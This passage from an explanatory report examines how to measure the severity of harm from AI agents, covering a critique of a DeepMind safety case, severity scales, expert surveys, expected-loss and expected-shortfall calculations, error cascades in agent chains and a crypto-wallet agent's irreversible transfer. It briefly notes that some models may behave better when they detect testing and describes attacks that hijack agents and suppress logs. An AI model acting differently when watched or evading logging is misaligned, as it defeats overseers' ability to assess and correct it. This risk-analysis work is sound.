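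So the reviewers set their own threshold, based on the RAISE Act and the NPSA scale: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties, from a single incident. (Their main text has "100–1000 deaths", which read literally would exclude an incident that killed 5,000. The appendix has the version they must have intended.)

The reviewers don't apply their $1 billion threshold consistently. To show that severe harm needs no exceptional stealth, they cite the CrowdStrike outage and the trading firm Knight Capital. On 1 August 2012, faulty code at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, less than half the threshold. The CrowdStrike outage exceeds the threshold if the UK estimate is right, so their objection still holds, but only that example supports it.

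The safety case also has no clear system boundary. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and surrounding software, nor how many copies would run. "Internal deployment" might have meant only Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Gmail.

For severity, these omissions are as serious as the missing threshold. The refund calculation could not have produced a ceiling without the number of agents and what each was allowed to do. An argument that one copy of a model can't cause a $1 billion loss doesn't apply to 10,000 copies that can each cause a $100,000 loss. The reviewers note that the Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind's policy for dangerous capabilities, doesn't cover structural risks from multiple agents, although DeepMind's researchers list such risks elsewhere.

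None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers couldn't determine whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it released the model or had published the case as research. They also praised DeepMind for disclosing its argument. Outsiders couldn't have found the gaps without that disclosure.

### Ordinal scales and their faults

Many assessments use a scale of severity levels instead of a threshold. These scales are ordinal, which means the levels are ranked but the distance between them has no fixed meaning. Saeri and colleagues used five levels and described each one for ten areas of harm, including privacy, civil rights and the environment. The descriptions for physical harm and financial loss are the easiest to compare.

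| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

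Averaging these levels can greatly understate the expected loss. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a page that charts the survey's results, explains its "expected severity" with a risk that has a 20% chance of being negligible, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic. The weighted average is 2.55, about halfway between minor and substantial, which corresponds to losses of around $1 million in the financial column. But a catastrophic loss is at least $100 billion, so a 5% chance of one adds at least $5 billion to the expected loss.

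Two risks with the same average score can also have very different expected costs. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does one with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm. The first costs at most $100 million, while the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion.

The name "expected severity" is misleading too, because the score also depends on probability. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, the survey asked how likely each level of harm was over five years. A low score could therefore mean a mild harm or a severe one that the experts thought unlikely. The full distribution over the five levels distinguishes the two cases.

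Each level is also very wide. The $460 million loss at Knight Capital is severe on this scale, and so is a loss 20 times as large. A loss of $50 billion has no level because it falls in a gap between severe and catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues first started the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test, partly because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They accepted the gap because a sixth level would have made the survey harder to answer.

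The death and dollar columns don't match either. If the lowest death toll and the lowest financial loss at each level are equally severe, then 100 deaths are as bad as losing $100 million, or $1 million per death. At the catastrophic level, a million deaths are as bad as losing $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. The RAISE Act's two figures would imply $20 million for each person killed or severely injured. The drafters probably never intended such exchange rates, but anyone who compares deaths with financial losses on a single scale is using them. Saeri and colleagues concede that their descriptions may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

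Some scales also build probability into their criteria. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent failures, rates severity by four criteria: the scope of the harm, whether people can reverse it, how autonomous the agent is when it fails, and whether anyone could detect the failure before it does harm. Scope and reversibility are part of severity. Early detection mostly affects probability, since a mistake that someone catches in time does no harm. Autonomy affects both severity and probability. If a person has to approve each refund, a wrongful one is less likely, and a run of them will probably end sooner.

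In the automotive standard that DeepMind's reviewers used as a comparison, engineers rate severity, exposure and controllability separately, then combine the ratings into a required level of rigour. A reader can then see whether a hazard scores highly because it is deadly or because drivers encounter it every day.

Syed and colleagues call their ratings illustrative and unvalidated. That caution is justified because they give no rule for turning their four criteria into a rating. They rate five of their 12 example failures "critical" and seven "high". An agent that sends spam to maximise email responses is rated critical, while one that deletes active files because their names contain "old" is rated only high. Deleted files are often harder to recover from than spam, so the ratings could easily be reversed.

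### What 272 experts expected

The survey by Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and can then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. They considered 24 kinds of AI risk but estimated severity only for those they knew about. For each of these, an expert divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of harm, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, then assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

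The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nothing changes. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in AI models and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With precautions, both averages fell to 12% and only five risks stayed above 10%, though all 24 remained at 5% or more.

These figures are very high, and there are several reasons to doubt them. The experts specialise in AI risk, many probably joined because it worries them, and they have no record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, although most of the difference could come from the tournaments' stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million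 deaths instead of one million.

The averages also don't show how much the experts disagreed. If 19 experts gave a risk no chance of catastrophe and one gave it 100%, the average would be 5%. Saeri and colleagues report that disagreement about severity was greatest for these extreme outcomes. The ranking of risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, but the top five risks are nearly tied, with average scores between 3.44 and 3.49.

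One of the 24 categories was multi-agent risks, which covered conflict and collusion between agents, cascading failures, new security weaknesses, and a lack of shared information and trust. Of the 272 experts, 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks, compared with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks. The category wasn't among the five with the highest average severity, but like the others, it still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with precautions in place.

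The experts may still have considered harm from groups of agents important. One described multi-agent systems as more a catalyst for other risks than a risk of their own, with coordinated cyberattacks as an example. An expert who thinks this way could count the damage from a thousand cooperating agents under cyberattacks and attribute little to the multi-agent category. Another expected many narrow agents to cause economic and social damage through lots of small misalignments, the kind of harm that a single-incident threshold is most likely to miss. A third feared that people would depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that they could no longer switch them off to find out what had gone wrong.

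## How can the size of the harm be calculated?

A threshold such as $1 billion is only useful if someone can estimate how much harm a deployment could cause. The estimate is easy for the refund agents because each payment has a limit and all the damage is in dollars. It is harder for most agents because the damage from a wrong action varies, people sometimes catch the action in time, and some of the damage has no price. Banks deal with similar uncertainty about loans, and Nagaraj and Lee have adapted the banks' method to agents.

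Their monograph, dated August 2026, starts with a single agent and works up over six chapters to large groups of agents, deliberate attackers and the stability of the financial system. It gives their own views, not the Federal Reserve's. Its dollar figures illustrate how the parts of the calculation interact and are not predictions about a real deployment.

### From bad loans to harmful actions

A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying three numbers: the probability that the borrower defaults, the amount outstanding at that point, and the share of it that the bank won't recover. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, explains the method in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). If a borrower owes $1 million, has a 2% chance of defaulting this year, and has pledged collateral that would bring in 60%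 of the debt, the expected loss is 2% × $1 million × 40% = $8,000.

Nagaraj and Lee replace the default with a harmful action by an agent, and the amount outstanding with the agent's reach:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity given harm × reach.

Severity given harm has two parts of its own:

severity given harm = magnitude × (1 − chance of detecting and repairing the harm in time).

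The calculation covers one episode, such as a single customer session. Each step has a probability h, called the hazard, of being harmful, so the probability of at least one harmful action over T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. In the monograph's main simulation, h is 0.004 and a session has 12 steps, so the probability is 1 − 0.996^12, or 4.7%.

The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a harmful action costs $10,000 for each account it touches, and the agent can reach 50 accounts. Staff detect the harm in time in 90% of cases and can repair 80% of what they detect. On average, they repair 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the damage, which leaves 28%, or $2,800 per account. The expected harm is 4.7% × $2,800 × 50, or about $6,600 a session.

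If repair either works completely or fails completely, about 1.3% of sessions lose $500,000 and the rest lose nothing. The average loss of $6,600 per session is a reasonable basis for a budget or an insurance premium, but the severity of a failure is $500,000, about 76 times as much.

When the hazard is small, doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles the probability of a harmful action. Going from 12 steps to 24, for example, raises it from 4.7% to 9.2%. The probability doesn't fully double because some sessions have a harmful action in both halves, and the formula counts each of these sessions once. Nagaraj and Lee are therefore wrong to write in the monograph that the probability more than doubles. Longer runs could still be disproportionately dangerous if early errors made later ones more likely, but the formula wouldn't apply then, because it requires a constant hazard.

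Insurers use a similar calculation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, multiplies severity by probability by usage, so the result covers all of a customer's use of its agents rather than one session. If the agent above handles 100 sessions a month, its expected harm is $660,000 a month. The multiplication works even if one session affects another's chance of failure, because the expected harms of individual sessions can always be added. It doesn't work for estimating the harm in a bad month, which depends heavily on whether failures happen together.

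The formula also needs a fixed amount of damage per account. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the formula is exact only when the total harm is the sum of the individual harms. In the bank run described earlier, the cost of a withdrawal depended on how many came before it, so magnitude has no single value. The assessor has to model the whole event for that kind of harm and can't start from one agent.

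### When one attack changes every factor

The three factors often get worse together. An attacker who takes control of an agent makes it act harmfully, may suppress the logs that staff would use to notice the problem, and may gain permissions that extend the agent's reach. In the simulation, attacks affect 3% of sessions. An attack raises the hazard from 0.004 to 0.18 per step, cuts the chance of detection and repair from 85% to 25%, and multiplies reach by 2.5.

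The table applies those changes to the invented agent with 50 accounts at $10,000 each. It uses the monograph's 85% for ordinary sessions instead of 72%.

| | Ordinary session (97%) | Session under attack (3%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a harmful action | 4.7% | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of the damage left after repair | 15% | 75% | 16.8% |
| Accounts within reach | 50 | 125 | 52.25 |
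| Expected harm | $3,500 | $851,000 | $29,000 |

An assessor who estimated each factor separately would have only the averages in the last column. Multiplying the first three averages together and then by $10,000 gives about $6,400, less than a quarter of the true average of $29,000. The 3% of sessions that are attacked account for 88% of the expected harm. Even the estimate of $851,000 for an attacked session may be too low, because a 12-step session with a hazard of 0.18 contains 2.2 harmful actions on average, and the formula counts them as one.

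Nagaraj and Lee's more detailed simulation runs 500,000 sessions and includes a small class of irreversible transfers with a median size of $80,000. Multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true mean is $1,775. One session in 1,000 loses more than $373,084, or 210 times the mean. Of the worst 1% of sessions, 98% are under attack.

The size of the attack's effects is an assumption in the simulation, so the results can't show that real attacks double the expected loss. They do show that multiplying separate estimates of the three factors can give a badly wrong answer even when each estimate is accurate.

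Banks have the same problem in a recession, when more borrowers default and their collateral is also worth less. The Basel Committee noted that loss rates averaged over many years can be too low for a downturn. It therefore requires banks that use their own estimates to supply "downturn" loss rates, which the calculation combines with a default probability for bad times. An operator of agents could similarly estimate hazard, repair and reach for one attack and multiply them to get the expected harm under that attack. The operator can then report this harm separately from the chance that the attack happens.

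### Quantiles and expected shortfall

Banks treat the average loss as an ordinary cost of business and cover it through interest rates and provisions. They hold capital against losses above the average. The Basel Committee based the amount of capital on a level that credit losses should exceed only once in a thousand years on average. It chose such a high level partly to allow for errors in the banks' own estimates.

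That level is a quantile, usually called value-at-risk in finance. The 99% quantile is the loss that 99% of cases don't exceed. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation it is $16,764, so one session in a hundred loses more than that. The quantile doesn't measure how much more. *Expected Shortfall Factor Models* (2026) notes that two sets of outcomes can have the same quantile but very different losses beyond it.

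Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst given share of cases. If Q(u) is the quantile at level u, the expected shortfall at level τ is

ES(τ) = 1/(1 − τ) × ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from τ to 1.

At the 99% level, this measure is the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. In the simulation it is about $166,000, nearly ten times the 99% quantile. Those sessions therefore contribute about $1,660 of the $1,775 mean loss, but the 99% quantile doesn't reflect how large their losses are.

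A quantile can also drop sharply when losses become rarer but no smaller. The invented agent loses $500,000 in 1.3% of sessions, so its 99% quantile is $500,000. Suppose the operator raises detection from 90% to 95% and repair from 80% to 90%. The loss then occurs in only 0.7% of sessions, and the 99% quantile falls to zero, even though a failure still costs $500,000. The expected shortfall falls only to $340,000. Similarly, in the monograph's simulation, Nagaraj and Lee set a limit of $2,500. As they add more review and better means of reversal, the quantile drops below the limit, but the expected shortfall stays above it because nobody can reverse the largest transfers.

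Another reason to avoid quantiles is that they can hide the risk of a system when its agents are assessed separately. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the standard example of two bonds that default independently, each with a probability of 3%. The same calculation applies to two agents that each have an independent 3% chance of losing $100,000. The 95% quantile is zero for either agent alone, but the chance that at least one fails is 5.9%, so the quantile for the pair is $100,000. An assessor who approved the agents one at a time would report zero twice and conclude that the system was safe. The 95% expected shortfall is $60,000 for each agent and about $102,000 for the pair. If the agents' losses simply add, the system's expected shortfall can never exceed the sum of the agents' expected shortfalls, so that sum is a safe upper estimate.

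Bank regulators have already made this switch for losses on traded assets, replacing the 99% quantile with expected shortfall at 97.5%, according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance*. When the Basel Committee announced the change in January 2016, it said the purpose was to capture "tail risk". Its summary, *The market risk framework in brief* (2019), says expected shortfall makes up for the quantile's shortcomings in handling extreme losses. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) applies both measures to AI and also allows for simpler ones, such as the probability that a service is down for more than 24 hours.

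Expected shortfall measures severity better than a quantile does, but it still depends on probability. The retailer's wrong policy line, for example, costs $1.2 million and occurs in one year out of 100, so the 99% expected shortfall for a year is $1.2 million. If a proofreader cuts the chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected shortfall falls to $120,000, because nine-tenths of the worst 1% of years now have no loss, even though the error still costs $1.2 million when it occurs.

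Calculating expected shortfall over incidents, instead of over years or sessions, avoids this problem. Suppose nine in ten wrong lines go unnoticed for two hours, and the tenth goes unnoticed for an eight-hour night shift and costs $4.8 million. The average loss in the worst 10% of incidents is then $4.8 million. An alarm that goes off after ten minutes would lower that figure, but a proofreader who catches most errors would not change it, provided that the errors that get through are of the same kind as before.

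Expected shortfall is also harder to estimate. The worst 1% of 500,000 simulated sessions contains 5,000 sessions, but an operator with 2,000 real sessions has only 20 to average, and a single very large loss can multiply that average. *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios* (2026) treats this estimation error as a separate risk and isolates it by using value-at-risk as a benchmark. If the loss distribution has an infinite mean, expected shortfall is also infinite.

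### Money, data and injury

All these calculations are in dollars. An agent can also expose medical records or injure someone, and Nagaraj and Lee argue against converting such harms into money. They describe harm as a vector, a list of numbers that are kept separate. Their example has three entries: financial loss in dollars, an index of data exposure and an index of compliance breaches. Each has its own limit, and a deployment is acceptable only if it stays within all of them.

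Their main argument is that nobody can defend a particular exchange rate between a dollar and an exposed record, so any rate is a value judgement presented as a constant. The choice of rate can change which deployment looks worse. Suppose one deployment could leak 10,000 customer records and another could lose $1 million. At $50 a record, the leak counts as $500,000, so the $1 million loss looks worse. At $200, the leak counts as $2 million and looks worse than the loss.

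Money can also remedy only one of these harms. A bank's capital can absorb a loss on any of its loans. A retailer can likewise use its reserves to pay for wrongful refunds, but money can't make a leaked address private again. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the equivalent of capital for agents is a set of controls, such as human review, narrower permissions and ways to reverse actions. Each control reduces only some harms.

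*AURA* (2025), a framework for assessing agents' actions, takes the opposite approach. It scores an action on several dimensions, then weights the scores and combines them into one figure, though it also keeps the breakdown. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, each expert likewise gave a single distribution of severity for each risk, covering all ten areas of harm. Nobody could check how, or whether, the experts weighed privacy against physical injury.

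A sceptic can reply that decisions force trade-offs anyway. An operator with a fixed budget has to choose whether to spend the next dollar on protecting data or on preventing compliance breaches, and that choice values one against the other. The monograph supports this reply. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the cheapest set of controls that meets all their limits, and then what the operator would save by loosening each limit slightly, which economists call the limit's shadow price. Loosening the data limit by one unit would save 0.48 units of cost, compared with 0.30 for the compliance limit. With these limits, the operator pays 1.6 times as much to avoid the last unit of data exposure as to avoid the last unit of compliance breach, so the limits are wrong if the operator thinks the two units are equally bad.

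The reply is right about decisions, but harms don't have to be merged when they are measured. A privacy officer who has separate figures can see the implied rate of 1.6 and object to it, but nobody can recover those figures from the total. So it makes sense to record each kind of harm in its own unit, and to state the exchange rate openly when a decision needs one. Governments already do this for death and injury when they decide how much to spend on safer roads.

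Some harms may be so bad that no saving should justify them, and Nagaraj and Lee set a separate hard limit for irreversible catastrophes. In their example, the chance of one must not exceed 1 in 1,000 per session. Like the retailer's $100 limit on each refund, this limit doesn't cap the total. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an operator with a million sessions a year could have 1,000 catastrophes and still comply.

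### The data that the calculation needs

Nagaraj and Lee say the central problem they leave unsolved is calibration, which means estimating these parameters from real data. Banks can calibrate their formula because borrowers default every year and banks record how much they recover. For agents, someone would have to collect at least the following data.

| Quantity | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Hazard per step | Traces in which a reviewer has marked every harmful action |
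| Detection and repair | Time from each harmful action to its discovery, and the share of the damage that staff reversed |
| Reach | Every permission each agent holds, including unused ones that an attacker could activate |
| Magnitude | Losses per account or record, with separate figures for money, data and injury |
| Dependence | All of the above for the same incidents, with their causes and the agents involved |
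| Usage | Number of sessions, and steps per session |

The hazard, or the rate of harmful actions per step, is the easiest quantity to estimate. At a rate of 0.004, 25,000 marked steps (about 2,100 sessions) would contain about 100 harmful actions, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. The rate of rare disasters is much harder to estimate. In the simulation, even unlimited human review leaves about 6.6 irreversible catastrophes per 10,000 sessions. To estimate that rate as precisely from observation, an operator would have to run about 150,000 sessions and let about 100 catastrophes happen.

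Some of the records exist, but mostly inside the companies that develop agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used millions of interactions with the company's coding agent and public API to examine how much autonomy people give agents and whether the agents' actions are risky. Data like these could help estimate usage and the number of steps between human checks. Safety results are scarcer. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a 2025 index of 30 agents, 25 of which had no public internal safety results.

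No systematic history of insurance claims for AI agents exists yet, so *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) sets the size of losses by scenario. It uses past cyber losses and software failures to check that the amounts are on the right scale, but not to estimate how often agents will fail. This is sensible because the cost of a leaked database depends little on whether a person or an agent leaked it, while agents could leak databases much more or less often than people do.

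Another possible source is red teaming, in which testers attack a system. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes it as a way to bound the upper end of severity, for instance by finding the most sensitive data that testers can get an agent to reveal. But the true worst case may be worse than any failure the testers manage to cause. Attackers also change their methods, so last year's attack rate is a poor guide to next year's. And some models may behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

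Where data are missing, experts can supply estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a modified Delphi method, in which each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval. A model can have tens of parameters, each with estimates for five levels of AI capability, so a full exercise may need hundreds of judgements. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that such experts are scarce and expensive, and that few of them know both AI development and the field where the harm would occur. Some wanted to test whether language models could supply the estimates instead, but others were concerned that nobody has validated this.

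Many assessors score the harm instead of calculating it. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, rates impact and likelihood separately from 1 to 5. For an agent that searches the web, it rates the impact of false content 4, because accuracy is a core feature of the product, and the impact of repeating personal data 2, because the data are already public. These reasons are sensible, and the separate ratings keep severity distinct from probability. But an assessor can't compare an impact of 4 with a threshold of $1 billion, or add up the scores of 200 agents to find their total harm.

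An operator with little data can still do part of the calculation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a series of increasingly detailed methods from the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. The first identifies the worst case, and the last produces a family of curves that show the probability of each level of harm and the analyst's confidence in it. The refund agents' ceiling of $600,000 an hour is near the simple end of this series, since it required only the number of agents, their speed and their payment limit. A curve for the same agents would show the chance of losing more than $100,000, $1 million or $5 million in a year. To draw it, the retailer would need to know how often employees get a policy line wrong and how long the error usually lasts. If it could only say that this happens between once a year and once a decade, it should draw one curve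 for each of those two rates.

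## Why can a small error cause a very large harm?

Doubling the number of cases or hours doubles the loss from the refund agents. In other systems, a small error can cause disproportionately large harm, and people then tend to call the possible harm "unbounded". That word has at least four meanings, and harm that is unbounded in one sense can have a firm limit in another.

### Four meanings of "unbounded"

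The ratio of harm to error may have no limit. Suppose a bank's software releases a $1 million transfer whenever an agent gives it a risk score below 0.50. The correct score is 0.51, but an error lowers it to 0.49 and the money goes to a fraudster. A change of 0.02 has caused a $1 million loss, which is $50 million per unit of score. If the score had moved only from 0.5001 to 0.4999, the ratio would have been $5 billion per unit. The ratio grows without limit as the change shrinks because the loss is still $1 million as long as the score crosses 0.50.

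The harm from a small error may keep growing until someone stops it. If an agent rents a server at $40 an hour for a test and never cancels it, the bill is $960 after a day and about $350,000 after a year.

The expected loss may be infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) uses the St. Petersburg paradox as an example. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins $2 if that is the first toss, $4 if it is the second, $8 if it is the third, and so on. The $2 prize has a 1/2 chance, the $4 prize a 1/4 chance, and so on, so each prize adds $1 to the average payout. The list of prizes never ends, so the average is infinite. Yet every game that ends costs whoever runs it a finite amount, and half of all games cost only $2.

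The possible loss may also have a limit that nobody has established. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the developer pashpashpash describes giving an agent a cryptocurrency wallet with $50,000 in it. An assessor who looked only at that deposit would have put the maximum loss at $50,000. But strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, worth roughly $450,000 on paper. The agent could never lose more than the wallet held, but that amount rose about tenfold without any decision by the owner.

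### Thresholds and small distances

The transfer goes wrong because the bank's rule jumps from sending nothing to sending $1 million at a score of 0.50. A function is continuous if any change in its output can be kept as small as one likes by keeping the change in its input small enough. Lipschitz continuity is a stronger property, in which the output changes by at most K times the change in the input, for some fixed number K. If a system has this property, anyone who knows K can work out how small an error must be to keep its effect small. The bank's rule has no such K because of the jump.

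Jumps like this are hard to avoid. A payment either leaves the bank or doesn't, so any rule that turns a continuous score into that decision must jump somewhere. The bank could let the permitted amount fall gradually, from $1 million at a score of 0.40 to nothing at 0.60. An error of 0.02 within that range would cost at most $100,000, but this doesn't help a customer who needs to send the full $1 million.

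*HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated finance system in which a fixed rule approves or rejects requests based on reports from seven specialist agents. With no defence, 88% of attacks succeeded when the researchers made the risk agent understate a risk, compared with 44% when they made the financial analyst report a false share price. They attribute the difference to the risk rating, which changes how later agents judge whether a request is legitimate.

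They also calculated an amplification factor, which divides the deviation across all agents by the deviation of the attacked agent alone. For the understated risk, it was 4.62. The factor is defined only if the attacked agent deviates, and it can grow without limit as that deviation approaches zero. The figure of 4.62 is an average for one simulated system and does not show how large a loss could be.

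Small errors in text, like small errors in scores, can cause large harms. Changing one digit in a 200-character payment instruction alters half a percent of the text, but it can send the whole payment to a stranger. Rewording every sentence, on the other hand, might change nothing that matters. Rahman and colleagues therefore score text and named entities separately. Their text score measures how similar two passages are, while their entity score is 0 if the entities match and 1 if they differ at all. Neither score measures the size of the loss, which depends on the amount sent and on whether the stranger returns it.

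Banks have long had a partial remedy for wrong digits. International account numbers include two check digits, chosen so that any single wrong digit makes the number invalid. The check doesn't catch the error when an agent copies another customer's complete, valid number.

### Gains along a chain

An error can also grow as it passes through a chain of agents. The gain of a stage is the change in its output divided by the change in its input, and the gains of successive stages multiply. Ten stages with a gain of 1.5 each turn an error of 1 into 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. With a gain of 0.9 each, they shrink it to about 0.35. Small differences in gain have a large effect in long chains. Lowering the gain from 1.5 to 1.4 in this example halves the final error to about 29.

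In practice, the gain can be below 1. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 experiments in which language models revised one another's answers across ten fields of knowledge. They scored hallucination, the share and degree of unsupported content, from 0 to 1. In chains of three agents, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a gain of about 0.8 at each handover. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the revisions removed some correct content along with the errors.

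An error can also do damage without growing. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) follows a wrong figure through a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. The researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The writer repeats the figure unchanged, a gain of exactly 1, and presents it as evidence of supply-chain trouble. The reviewer has no source documents to check it against and approves the report. Although the number stays the same, the error becomes harder to find. A detector based on GPT-4o caught 72.0% of such errors at the first stage and 50.9% at the fourth.

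The two studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't contradict each other. A later agent can often use what its model has learned to correct an error about general knowledge, but it probably can't correct an error in a company's accounts that way.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether multiplying gains predicts how an error affects a whole system. They fed agents erroneous information, measured how much each agent's output changed, and combined the results along every path through the workflow. Their predictions ranked conditions well, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 against measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a method that linked the original error directly to the final output. They predicted the size of the effects less accurately, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

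These gains are estimates of typical behaviour, and Yu and colleagues state that they are not certified limits. A chain with an average gain of 0.9 can still pass on a wrong account number in full. Their discrepancy scale also has a maximum of 1, unlike dollar losses, so it can't show long-run growth. With a gain of 1.5 at each of ten stages, any initial discrepancy above 0.017 would exceed that maximum.

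A proven upper limit can be too high to be useful. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proves that if each of N agents in a chain leaks at most an amount ε of private information, the whole chain leaks at most (2ᴺ − 1)ε, with the earliest agents contributing most to the limit. For ten agents, the limit is 1,023ε. If ε is a tenth of a bit, the limit is about 102 bits. A random nine-digit number contains only about 30 bits, so the limit does not rule out a leak of the entire number.

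A longer chain also gives errors more chances to occur, just as a longer session does for a single agent. If each stage independently makes an error 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error over 100 stages is 63%. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) proposes inserting a group of checking agents at regular intervals. In the paper's model, this could keep the final error rate below a fixed level for a chain of any length, provided the checkers correct more errors than they make. An experiment would have to confirm this prediction.

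### Accumulation and stored errors

A small error can cause a large total harm even without a gain above 1. If an agent converts 40,000 invoices of $2,000 each at an exchange rate that is wrong by half a percent, each invoice is off by $10, which few people would notice, but the total error is $400,000. The effect is proportional to the error, and it is large only because the error applies to $80 million.

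Limits on single actions don't prevent a small error from causing a very large harm. Reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy, has the same problem. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, point out that nearly every reinsurance contract has a maximum claim, but a reinsurer may hold many contracts on the same source of risk. Each new contract raises the most the reinsurer can lose.

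Control engineers say a system has bounded-input, bounded-output stability if its output stays within some limit whenever its input does. The forgotten server lacks this stability because its total bill grows without limit, even though its price never exceeds $40 an hour. The bank's transfer rule meets the definition, since one decision can never release more than $1 million.

Continuity and stability protect against different things. The transfer rule is stable but has a jump, while the server bill has no jump but isn't stable. Stability also guarantees only that losses have a limit, so a system that could lose up to $1 trillion would pass the test for stability.

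Stored errors can accumulate in the same way. Suppose agents add five wrong entries a week to a shared customer file, and staff find and correct 10% of the wrong entries each week. The number of wrong entries follows

next week's errors = 0.9 × this week's errors + 5,

and levels off at 50, where staff remove as many as the agents add. If nobody corrects anything, the file contains 260 wrong entries after a year and the number keeps rising. (If agents also copy old errors into new entries, growth can be much faster, as it is when errors spread from agent to agent.)

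One stored error can cause harm repeatedly. If an agent saves the wrong bank account for a supplier that receives $80,000 a month, the loss is $80,000 after one payment and $960,000 after a year. The loss depends on how often other agents use the entry, which nobody can tell from the original mistake alone.

Experiments by Rahman and colleagues suggest that manipulating a group of agents does more harm when the effects are delayed or recur than when they are immediate. In the same groups of agents, the average impact on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.30 with immediate effects and 0.49 with delayed or recurring ones, some of which came through shared memory. The amplification factor was almost the same, at 1.47 and 1.49, so it didn't reflect the greater harm. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, so the difference between the conditions is more informative than the scores themselves.

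### When nobody can undo the action

Most organisations rely on correcting mistakes after they happen. In the earlier example of an agent that could damage 50 accounts, repairs cut the average damage from $10,000 to $2,800 per account, but they would save nothing if the action were irreversible. Speed can have the same effect. *The Law of Stop* notes that a stop command that arrives seconds late may come after the harm.

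Nagaraj and Lee prove that detection and repair cannot work against irreversible harm, however much an operator spends on them. They also argue that the long-run chance of an irreversible catastrophe is the same under every monitoring policy. These results depend mainly on the assumption that a review cannot intercept the irreversible action, and they follow almost directly from it. The assumption fits a payment that takes effect at once, but not one that waits an hour in a queue where a reviewer can cancel it.

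Several of these mechanisms combined in February 2026 in the case of the agent with the cryptocurrency wallet. According to its developer, a tool call's name exceeded a 200-character limit, and the resulting error made the agent's session impossible to load, so the developer started a new one. The agent could recover its habits from old transcripts, including sending tokens to strangers who asked for money, but it no longer had a record of the 52 million tokens it had received as a gift.

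A stranger then asked the agent for about $320. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and checked the balance only afterwards. It mistook the entire balance for the tokens it had just bought and sent all of it. The agent could not reverse the transfer, which was worth about 1,400 times the request at the developer's valuation.

The amount of harm is uncertain. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, values the tokens at roughly $250,000. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) values them at about $442,000 but reports that the recipient sold part of them for only about $40,000. It also mentions observers who suspected a decimal or interface error, so the developer's explanation isn't the only one. Whichever figure is right, nobody could have predicted it from the 200-character limit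 alone. The size of the loss depended on what the wallet held and on the agent's permission to send everything at once.

### Heavy tails

If small errors sometimes cause enormous losses, an operator's past losses may be a poor guide to its average loss. Statisticians often describe such losses with the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (θ / x)^α, for x of at least θ.

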